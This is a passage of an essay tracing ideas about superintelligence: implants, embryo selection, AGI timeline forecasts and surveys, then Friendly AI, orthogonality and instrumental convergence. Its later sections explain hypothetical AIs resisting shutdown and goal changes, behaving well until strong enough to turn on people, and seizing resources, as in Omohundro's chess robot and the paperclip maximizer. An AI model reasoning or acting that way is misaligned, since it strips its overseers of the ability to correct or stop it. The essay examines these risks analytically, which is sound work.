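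The data rates support his argument about input. Bostrom put the capacity of the retina at nearly 10 million bits per second. Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 25 characters a second, or 125 bits at five bits per character. The eye can therefore deliver about 80,000 times as much data as the reader is using. An implant would only add to this spare capacity, and the reader would still have to understand the text.

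Information flows out of the brain more slowly than it flows in, and an implant that sped up the output could help people who cannot speak. Bostrom described patients with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, spelling out a few words a minute by moving a cursor with their thoughts. Five words a minute is about 2.5 bits per second, while ordinary speech at 150 words a minute carries about 75. An implant that matched the speed of speech would be enormously valuable to these patients, but it would give a healthy person little more than a microphone and speech recognition software already provide.

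Sending thoughts from one brain to another without words is difficult because each brain represents concepts in its own way, so there is no common format in which to send them. Bostrom thought that a device able to translate between two brains in real time would probably be as hard to build as AGI. In that case, its builders could run the AGI on an ordinary computer, and no one would need surgery.

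He did give some evidence in favour of implants. Researchers had recorded from one or two dozen electrodes in one part of a rat's hippocampus, a region involved in memory, while the rat remembered which of two levers to press. A microprocessor learned the firing pattern for each lever and sent an especially clear version to a neighbouring part. The rats then did better on the task than they normally could. An implant can evidently improve on a healthy brain, at least when there are only two possible things to remember. Nobody knew whether the method would work for richer memories, or whether it had a hidden drawback such as making old habits harder to unlearn.

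Implants have a long generation time because each new version may require another operation and a period in which the brain adapts to it, while an external computer can be replaced in an afternoon. Bostrom wrote that human applications normally take at least a decade to get from the laboratory to the clinic. In the discussion below *SRG 4*, one participant argued that a team of people with ever better AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another answered that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. This also applies to implants, because if the computer keeps improving while the brain stays the same, the person's share of the work shrinks.

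### Choosing among embryos

Genetic enhancement would start with IVF, in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body and usually obtain several embryos. A clinic can remove a cell from each embryo and read its DNA. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants that each have a tiny effect, so the clinic would add up these effects to give each embryo a polygenic score, then implant the one with the highest score.

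Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, explains that siblings' IQs vary around their parents' average with a standard deviation of 7 to 11 points. Shulman and Bostrom used 7.5 points and simulated ten million couples. The best of ten embryos averaged 11.5 IQ points above an embryo chosen at random.

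A short formula gives the same result and shows what happens when the score is less accurate:

gain in IQ points = i × 15 × √(v/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population, and v is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. The formula halves v because the genetic variance among siblings is only about half that among unrelated people. The factor i is the average lead of the best embryo in a group, measured in standard deviations: 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom's spread of 7.5 points corresponds to a score that predicts half the variation.

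| Embryos to choose from | Score predicts 50 per cent | Score predicts 33 per cent | Score predicts 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 3.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 9.4 points | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 15.3 points | 3.8 points |

The first column assumes that geneticists know the effect of every relevant common variant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on data from 2016 and 2017, uses the more cautious figure of 33 per cent and gets a ceiling of 9 points for the best of ten embryos. Actual scores were far less accurate when Shulman and Bostrom wrote. *SRG 4* cites studies from around that time that could predict only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in intelligence, which would have made the gain from ten embryos about two points. Going from ten embryos to a hundred adds only about 60 per cent to the gain, whatever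 the accuracy of the score.

Later studies of disease risk give further reasons to expect small gains. Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021), in *What's the use?*, reported that a theoretical model of screening embryos against traits that depend on many genes predicts few benefits. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* compared choosing an embryo by its genetic score for breast cancer with choosing one by the usual grading of embryo quality. The embryos chosen typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and nobody knows whether that would affect a child's health. According to the study, polygenic scores also work less well within families than in the general population, which matters because a couple choosing between embryos is always comparing siblings.

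*Foretelling the Future*, a review of embryo testing prepared in 2025, describes polygenic screening as still experimental, with most of the data coming from models instead of clinical outcomes. These studies do not measure intelligence in children born after selection, but they suggest that 11.5 points is an estimate for an ideal score, well above what a clinic could promise.

### A loop of twenty years or more

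Gains could be much larger if selection continued over several generations. Bostrom put the upper limit at 65 IQ points after five generations of parents choosing the best of ten embryos, and 130 points after ten. IQ tests rank people against other people, so it is hard to know what a score that far above everyone else would mean. At 20 to 30 years per generation, five generations would take a century or more.

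Iterated embryo selection is a proposed shortcut, which an encyclopedia entry of the same name on the Effective Altruism Forum traces to a description Shulman published in 2009. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom allowed six months or less for the cells to mature, so five rounds might take two and a half years. But they thought the method might put off many couples because it would weaken the usual genetic relationship between parents and children. Scientists would also need either a large pool of donors or to devote some of the selection effort to avoiding the effects of inbreeding.

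Each round of embryo selection takes six months, but the scientists in charge would be no more intelligent in the fifth round than in the first. The feedback loop closes only when the enhanced children grow up and improve the method themselves. With two and a half years of selection, nine months of pregnancy and 20 years of childhood and education, one full loop takes about 23 years and three take about 70.

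Genetic enhancement alone can't produce a takeoff in months. Each generation might be much more capable than the last, but children of smarter parents don't grow up in half the time. The rounds of improvement therefore can't keep getting shorter as they do in the speed explosion, so growth can't become singular.

A commenter on *SRG 4* rewrote Good's argument with "person" in place of "machine". Another commenter objected that even the most gifted person would not have time to master every field, and so would not meet Good's definition. Apart from that objection, the argument works about as well for people as for machines, but each generation would take decades. Good's argument can therefore support a very slow explosion as easily as a fast one, and anyone who expects a fast one needs a separate reason to do so.

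The first round would also start slowly. Bostrom allowed five to ten years to find enough of the relevant genes, ten years for many parents to take up the practice, and 20 to 25 years for their children to start contributing. Together, these delays meant that any significant effect on society would come around 2050 or later. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone might have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They expected very large changes only if sperm and eggs made from stem cells became usable in people.

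### Why attention moved to AI

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that brain emulation had a well-defined goal that engineers might reach by extending existing technology, while AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success. They also mentioned that AI might overtake emulation.

By 2014 Bostrom expected AI to come first even if brain emulation progressed quickly. Researchers who understood only part of how the brain works might use that knowledge to build brain-inspired AI long before they could emulate a whole human brain. He thought genetic enhancement was too slow to compete and implants were an unlikely source of superintelligence. People enhanced by any of these methods might also speed up AI by working on it.

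The short generation time of software also favoured AI. Emulation has remained a very small field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on its objectives, and that the total is probably no more than 5,000 even when overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software are included.

### The case for starting with a human mind

People who still favour emulation or enhancement often do so because they think it is safer. An AI's designers have to give it acceptable values, whereas a person already has values, and a faithful copy of that person would have them too. Bostrom uses the term "augmentation" for taking a mind with acceptable motives and making it more capable while trying to preserve those motives. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a related hope that AI systems with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align.

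The argument has some force, because a human mind comes with concern for other people, a sense of fairness and much unspoken knowledge about what people want, none of which anyone has to program. But it would also bring the less pleasant parts of human nature, which was why Vinge could not conclude that amplification was safe. Many people who behave well among equals might not if they could think a thousand times faster than everyone else and make copies of themselves.

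An emulation might also be unfaithful in ways that are hard to detect. Bostrom thought the first emulations would probably be imperfect, and described one that could do most of a person's intellectual work but had some distinctly inhuman dispositions. A developer who wanted to sell that work might have little reason to wait until the dispositions were right. If research on emulation led to brain-inspired AI first, that AI might use some of the brain's methods without sharing anyone's values. Funding emulation for the sake of safety could then bring forward the kind of AI that supporters of emulation hoped to avoid.

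Genetic enhancement largely avoids these problems, because the enhanced would be children who grow up among other people, and the changes would be slow enough for society to notice. One commenter on *SRG 4* suggested developing it faster so that more intelligent people could work on the risks from AI. Another replied that more intelligent people can also have more dangerous ideas. The proposal also depends on timing, because a child conceived at the end of 2026 would turn 20 in 2047 and could help make AI safe only if superintelligence had not arrived by then.

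## Why a few decades: forecasts since 1988 and how they have fared

Whether 2047 would be too late depends on when machines reach human level. For a long time, most forecasters predicted that date by estimating how many operations per second the human brain performs, then extending the trend in computer speed until it reached that number.

### Counting the brain's operations

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, because robot vision programs already did a similar job:

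1. The retina picks out edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated Deep Blue at about a thirtieth of that estimate, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of how much brainpower Kasparov could apply, so the agreement between the two fractions does little to confirm the estimate.

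Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted the signals between neurons instead:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ and treated it as an upper limit, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to be detectable above the noise. He used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as his lower figure.

To turn these numbers into dates, suppose that the fastest computer in 1998 does 10¹² operations a second and that speed doubles every 18 months. Reaching 10¹⁴ takes 6.6 doublings, or about 10 years. Reaching 10¹⁷ takes 16.6 doublings, or about 25 years. The choice of brain estimate alone therefore moves the date by 15 years, from 2008 to 2023.

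The next table repeats the calculation for other doubling times and two more estimates. Kurzweil used 2 × 10¹⁶. The highest figure comes from a 2005 postscript, in which Bostrom worked out what a whole brain would need at the level of detail planned for Blue Brain, a project to model part of the cortex neuron by neuron.

| Operations a second needed | Source of the estimate | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
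|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec | 2005 | 2008 | 2011 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil | 2012 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 10¹⁷ | Bostrom | 2015 | 2023 | 2031 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | Blue Brain level of detail | 2022 | 2034 | 2047 |

The figure of "a few decades" comes from exponential growth in computing speed. Under such growth, a thousandfold difference between estimates of the brain's computing power shifts the date by only ten doublings, so very different estimates all give dates within about fifty years of 1998. These dates depend on the trend continuing and on speed being the only thing machines lack.

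The date also depends on how much the computer can cost. Moravec thought nobody would tie up a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when millions of real people were available, so he forecast when the same power would cost about $1,000. Getting there from $10 million takes another 13 doublings of computing power per dollar, which moved his date from about 2008 to the 2020s.

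### The dates they reached

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his expectations had changed over thirty years. In 1974 he estimated that the brain performed 10¹² operations a second, and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in about ten years by wiring together a million chips. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written in 1978, still suggested human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". *Mind Children* (1988) raised the estimate to 10¹³ and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. Ten years later he raised it again to 10¹⁴, and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that by about 2030. His estimate of the brain's speed had risen a hundredfold, but his date moved mainly because he stopped expecting anyone to fund an early attempt.

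Yudkowsky put a date of 2021 on the shrinking series of doublings that Chalmers quotes. He calculated it from the computing speeds of the time, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's power, in the opening of an essay that Papworth (2005) reproduces in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*.

Kurzweil's dates are the best known. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly given 2029 as the year AI will match people at everything they do. By 2045, he says, people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The later date extends the same trend in computing power per dollar. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he calculated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ operations a second, so a trillion dollars would buy 10³⁵. Ten billion human brains, at 10¹⁶ operations a second each, total 10²⁶, a billionth as much.

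This assumes that the trend continues at its old pace for many years after machines match people. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) recalls asking Kurzweil, at a talk in about 2004, why a speed explosion would not bend the curve upwards once machines were designing the chips. Kurzweil replied that faster research was what would keep the trend going. On his view, it only offsets the growing difficulty of the problems. His forecast of 2045 therefore assumes steady exponential growth and does not depend on the kind of intelligence explosion Good described.

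### The hardware came, but human-level AI did not

Supercomputers reached the speeds Bostrom forecast within the periods he gave. He started from a machine that did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second in December 1997, and calculated that the fastest computers would reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ by October 2005. He expected computers to reach his upper figure, 10¹⁷, between 2015 and 2024, and the American supercomputer Summit passed it in 2018.

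Cheap hardware is close to Moravec's schedule too. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for about $2,000, does roughly 10¹⁴ basic calculations a second. Kurzweil was less accurate. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2023, about 400 times as much per dollar as the card provides.

Yet nobody had human-level AI in 2005 or 2018. Moravec had offered part of an explanation in 1998. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers' budgets shrank as prices fell, so they kept working on machines that did about a million instructions a second, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect. After 1990 their machines sped up, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars across the country. This is good evidence that weak hardware had held AI back, but it doesn't show that powerful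 hardware would be enough to produce human-level AI.

Bostrom did allow time for software. He expected that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns for engineers to copy the principles, though he called this fifteen-year estimate "a wild guess". He also thought that backpropagation, a standard way of training artificial neural networks, worked for up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Engineers have since used it to train networks with many billions of adjustable connections, while neuroscientists still do not know how the brain learns. In 2008 he clarified that he had only outlined a case for superintelligence by 2033, which he considered less than 50 per cent likely.

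Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a general version of the software objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that software as capable as a person would require a scientific understanding of the mind, and that such understanding does not grow exponentially. Each advance in understanding the brain, they wrote, requires more specialised knowledge and more elaborate theory than the last, an effect they called the complexity brake.

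Moravec and Bostrom had already given reasons to think the brain's initial design is much simpler than the finished brain. The human genome contains only a few billion bits, too few to specify every connection among 100 billion neurons. The cortex is also flexible. When experimenters sent visual signals to the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, it became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. So a builder might need only a rough layout and a few learning rules, and could leave the rest to training.

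The history of AI since 2011 supports this reply. Engineers have made rapid progress by training large networks on data, without first working out how the mind works. The complexity brake describes progress in brain emulation better than it describes progress in AI.

### Yudkowsky against his own method

By 2021 Yudkowsky rejected the whole method, including the version he had used as a teenager. He argued that when AGI arrives depends on the computing power available, how much people know about building minds, and the computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but nobody knows how to graph the other two, and missing either one is enough to ruin the forecast.

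Yudkowsky illustrated the problem by comparing computation to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy in completely different ways, and he thinks they use computation just as differently.

In Yudkowsky's essay, which is a dialogue, an imaginary Moravec gives a reasonable answer close to Chalmers's argument from evolution: if evolution produced general intelligence with about this much computation, human engineers with the same amount shouldn't find it very hard. Yudkowsky replied that, by the same argument, existing supercomputers should already have been better at matching the agility and vision of spiders. He accepted that more knowledge reduces the computing power needed while better hardware increases the computing power available, so the two will eventually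 meet, but he denied that anyone could calculate when.

He also cited a rule, which he credits to Charles Platt, that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. Vinge's thirty-year forecast fits the rule, as does the report that prompted Yudkowsky's essay. Ajeya Cotra wrote that report in 2020 for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and her median forecast was about 2050.

### A forecast that probably came out too late

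Cotra's report, known as *Bio Anchors*, estimated the computation needed to train a human-level system, whereas Moravec had estimated only the computation needed to run one. She made several rough guesses, or anchors, and took a weighted average. The largest anchor was the total computation of all animal brains over evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ operations. Training the largest AI system of 2020 had taken about 10²³.

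Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compared the forecast with later data. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. Her main mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress, the improvement in how much developers can achieve with the same computing power. She assumed about 30 per cent a year, but the measured figure was about 200 per cent. Together with some smaller errors, this led her to expect effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

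Alexander describes the gap to AGI in the model as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in nearly 22 years, while 10.7-fold growth would close it in less than 12, about ten years sooner.

Cotra had based her figure for algorithmic progress mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for AGI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Researchers later found that algorithmic progress can be about ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image test was an easy one. The report also gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.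 Marius Hobbhahn had warned that it was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain inputs.

When the analyst John Crox put the measured growth rates into a later version of the model, it gave 2030 instead of 2043. Alexander sees this as encouraging for the method, but so far the corrected date has only been shown to agree with current opinion, which could also be wrong. Yudkowsky had also expected AGI before 2050, though he thought a new approach to AI would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander argues that no such change had happened by early 2026.

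### Asking people instead

Other researchers have asked people for dates. Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013, and the research group AI Impacts has run four since 2016, including the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel, and Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts. The table gives the latest result from each. The median is the date by which the middle respondent sees a 50 per cent chance of the forecast event.

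| Source and date of answers | Who answered | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people, including 29 of the 100 most-cited AI authors | Machines can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
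| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Panel of experts, plus superforecasters | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "general AI", July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | One system passes a two-hour conversation test, assembles a model car, and does well on knowledge and programming tests | October 2032 |
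| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | One system passes an easier conversation test, a language puzzle test and a school maths exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |

Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people, and fewer than a third replied. The most-cited authors gave a median of 2050, ten years later than the median for the whole group. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) summarises the survey evidence in Bostrom's 2014 book as pointing to human-level AI around 2040 to 2050.

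The AI Impacts series is better for measuring changes of opinion, because its questions have stayed nearly identical. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts collected answers for the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio gives those results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

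| Year of answers | Machines can do every task | Years away | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

By Platt's rule, the third column should stay at 30. Instead, it fell by 27 years over an eight-year period, with the sharpest drop between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Metaculus forecasters have also moved their estimate for general AI earlier, from about 2040 in late 2022 to about 2032 now.

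The last column is harder to explain. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task by 2042 could also do every occupation by then. Yet researchers who considered occupations gave a date 56 years later. According to Portfolio, the survey's authors do not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. The gap is almost three times the change in the task date since 2016, so it would be unwise to treat 2042 as a precise estimate.

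### Why the dates differ by decades

Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. A system could meet the weaker Metaculus definition with good test scores and skill at one video game, long before it could replace a surgeon. But definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute excludes work that is mainly physical and AI Impacts includes it, so the institute's milestone should be easier to reach, yet its experts give a later date.

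The institute's question is unusual in another way. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it reported a median 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. The dates of 2050 and 2047 assume that this happens. Half of 80 per cent is 40 per cent, so the experts' figures imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and the date at which the chance reaches 50 per cent must be later still. (This is approximate, because medians from a group don't combine exactly.)

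Respondents are also predicting what other panellists will say. The institute originally presented answers to a similar question as probabilities that AI would progress rapidly by 2030. After criticism in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, the institute reworded the result to say that the average expert expected 23 per cent of panellists to judge that rapid progress had occurred. Someone certain of rapid progress could still give a low answer if they expected their colleagues to disagree.

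Who answers also matters. The panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy and colleagues, 2025) includes economists as well as computer scientists and technologists. AI Impacts invites people who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and only 10 per cent of those invited to the latest round replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of this kind may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Portfolio reports that the survey probably reaches too few staff at the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less than they used to, which could bias the results in the other direction.

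People at those companies tend to expect faster change. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at the AI company Anthropic with the American public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, against 5 per cent of US workers.

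That difference is hard to interpret. Anthropic's employees see new systems before anyone else, and their work includes a lot of programming, which AI already does well. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and they may gain financially if they are right.

The forecasts also differ in how recent they are. When AI Impacts published its latest results, the answers were 21 months old, while Metaculus forecasters can update theirs on any day. If the expected dates kept getting earlier after December 2024, as they had since 2022, a survey taken in September 2026 would have produced a date before 2042.

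One way to choose between the groups is to check their shorter-term forecasts. Todd (2026) did this in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which covers the 18 months before October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. Todd found that his own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

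This gives some reason to prefer the earlier dates in the table and give less weight to the superforecasters' 2047. But it is weaker evidence about AGI than about next year's systems, because forecasters can be too cautious about the next 18 months and still be right that the last few obstacles will take decades.

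## 2001 to 2014: whether a superhuman intelligence would value human interests

I. J. Good wanted the first ultraintelligent machine to be docile but did not explain how to make it so. Some hoped this would be unnecessary, because if people grow kinder as they grow wiser, a far wiser mind might be far kinder too. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, attribute a philosophical version of this idea to Immanuel Kant, who thought that more rational beings see more clearly what is right and are more strongly moved to do it.

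Yudkowsky held a similar view in the late 1990s. By his later account, he reasoned that if anything is really right, a superintelligence would discover it and do it, so people should build one as soon as they could. Within a few years he had decided that this was a mistake and that somebody would have to design good values into it.

### Friendly AI

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out how to build "Friendly AI", his term for systems that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. The document was nearly book length and was published by the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky ruled out any method that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a method would fail once the AI improved. He also thought it prudent to assume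 that nobody could restrain the AI by force. For both reasons, the AI's own goals would have to be good.

Yudkowsky argued that films about rebellious robots give people the wrong idea of the danger. Selfishness and the urge to retaliate evolved in animals, and an AI need not have either. But kindness also evolved, so an AI need not have that either.

Defining what counts as friendly is harder. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on, although both want fewer accidents. A friendly AI controlling traffic would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. Its designers would not have to settle the dispute in advance, because the right action depends on a fact the AI can discover. Yudkowsky admitted he could not think of an interesting issue on Earth where people disagree only about the facts. Many disputes would presumably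 continue even if everyone agreed on them.

When people asked for a short definition of friendliness, Yudkowsky sometimes included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He meant this for human listeners, who can fill in the rest. A sceptic might object that an AI told to solve a famous mathematical problem, the Riemann Hypothesis, could turn the whole solar system into computers and kill everyone in the process. Yudkowsky replied that the sceptic and the audience both recognise this as unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood how people make such judgements might recognise it too. The designers would also have to make the AI act on those judgements, since it could understand them perfectly and use them only to predict what people will do.

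Cheaper computing does not help much with making AI friendly. Alex_Altair explains in a summary, also called *Creating Friendly AI*, that programmers with powerful computers might build an AI by brute force without understanding it well, but building a friendly one requires that understanding. The hardware trend behind Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts could therefore hasten AI without hastening friendly AI.

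### Almost any goal

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the case against automatic good values in a more exact form. He distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. (Orthogonal lines are at right angles, so a position along one tells you nothing about the position along the other.)

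Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A route planner that can find the fastest way to a hospital can find the fastest way to a casino just as well. He wrote "more or less any" goal because there are exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

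The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom did not want to depend on Hume, so he borrowed a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought such a preference irrational. Bostrom replied that the man might still be an excellent planner, and that planning ability is what makes an agent powerful.

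The argument for the orthogonality thesis shows that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible, but not that one is likely. Bostrom described the thesis as a claim about logical possibility. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people treat this possibility as a likelihood and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong tried to narrow the gap by arguing that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could physically exist, and that people able to build human-level AI could give it any goal they liked. Even so, the ability to build an AI with a bad goal doesn't make it likely that people will build one by accident.

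Bostrom gave one reason to think that accidents are likely. A programmer can specify "calculate the decimals of pi" in a few lines, but nobody knows how to specify human welfare, so the simple goal is probably easier to build. This reason is stronger for an AI whose programmers write its goal explicitly than for one that learns from human examples, as present systems largely do.

### Why a harmless goal might do harm

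The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even an AI that only wanted to calculate pi could be dangerous. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) described tendencies that he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, applied the argument to a robot built only to play chess. The robot would have a reason to stop its owners from turning it off, because it could not play chess while off.

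Suppose that such a robot wins 1,000 games a year and wants to win as many as possible. Its owners plan to unplug it in a year. If it cooperates, it will win 1,000 more games. If it disables the switch, it can run for ten years and win 10,000, but if it tries and fails, they will unplug it at once. An attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10 per cent:

chance of success × 10,000 games > 1,000 games

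The robot doesn't need to fear death to do this. It behaves perfectly well as long as its chance of success is below 10 per cent, so its owners can learn little from its good behaviour while it is weak about what it would do if it became stronger. Bostrom made the same point about an AI that calculates pi. It might cooperate with people for years, then turn on them as soon as it expected to calculate more digits without them.

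The result depends on the goal extending into the future. A robot whose goal covered only the current game would have no reason to stop its owners from unplugging it next year.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble following this logic, but that members of his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

Bostrom called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis: agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. He listed five of these shared goals and gave exceptions to each.

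| Instrumental goal | Why it helps with most final goals | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can keep working towards its goal | Copies with the same goal can do the work |
| Keeping the same final goals | Its future self will go on serving its present goal | A change of goal wins it a valuable deal |
| Becoming more intelligent | It makes better decisions | It can get reliable advice more cheaply |
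| Better technology | It gets more from the same materials | Development costs more than it would gain |
| More resources | Almost any project can use matter and energy | Rivals already hold them, or it lacks the technology to use them |

Omohundro also thought that a self-improving AI would tend to remove its own irrationalities. His example was a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore keeps travelling in circles. Bostrom was less sure, because an agent that rarely meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies may lose little by keeping them, and fixing them takes effort. Much of the theory describes an ideally consistent agent, but a real AI might be powerful without being one.

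### The paperclip example

Bostrom's best-known illustration is older than either thesis. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. He gave it just a few sentences, but with his later reasoning filled in, the argument goes like this:

1. A well-meaning team makes a serious mistake in designing the AI's goals, and it ends up wanting as many paperclips as possible.
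2. There is no number at which it has enough, so it always has a reason to make more.
3. If people switched it off or changed its goal, there would be fewer paperclips, so it resists both.
4. Paperclips require matter and energy, which the Earth contains, as do human bodies.
5. The AI is far better than people at planning and technology, so it succeeds. It converts the Earth into paperclip factories, and then starts on space.

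The AI in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment never hates anyone. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), an encyclopedia-style article, explains that paperclips make a good example because nobody is likely to choose making them as a goal and few people have strong feelings about them. If the goal were to cure cancer or win a war, readers might be distracted by whether it was worth the harm.

The example shows that a goal can be deadly without being malicious if it has no limit and nothing can stop the agent pursuing it. It is not evidence that a real AI would have a single unlimited goal, or that one AI could overpower everybody else, because both are premises of the story. Step 5 is easier to believe if the takeoff is fast.

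Bostrom pointed out that asking for only 32 paperclips may not solve the problem. After making them, the AI could still be slightly unsure that it had counted correctly. Another check would make it a little more certain, and so would building more equipment for checking. If the AI doesn't have to give up anything it cares about to keep checking, it has no reason to stop. The instruction would therefore also have to limit how much certainty the AI seeks or how many resources it may use.

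Bostrom saw reason for hope in the AI's resistance to changing its goal. An AI with a friendly top goal would not deliberately give it up, just as a friend who really cares about you would refuse a pill that made him want to hurt you. The initial choice of goal is therefore extremely important, because the goal would be hard to change later, whether good or bad. Bostrom limited the argument to minds with a clearly identified top goal, which he doubted people have.

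### Would it discover what is right?

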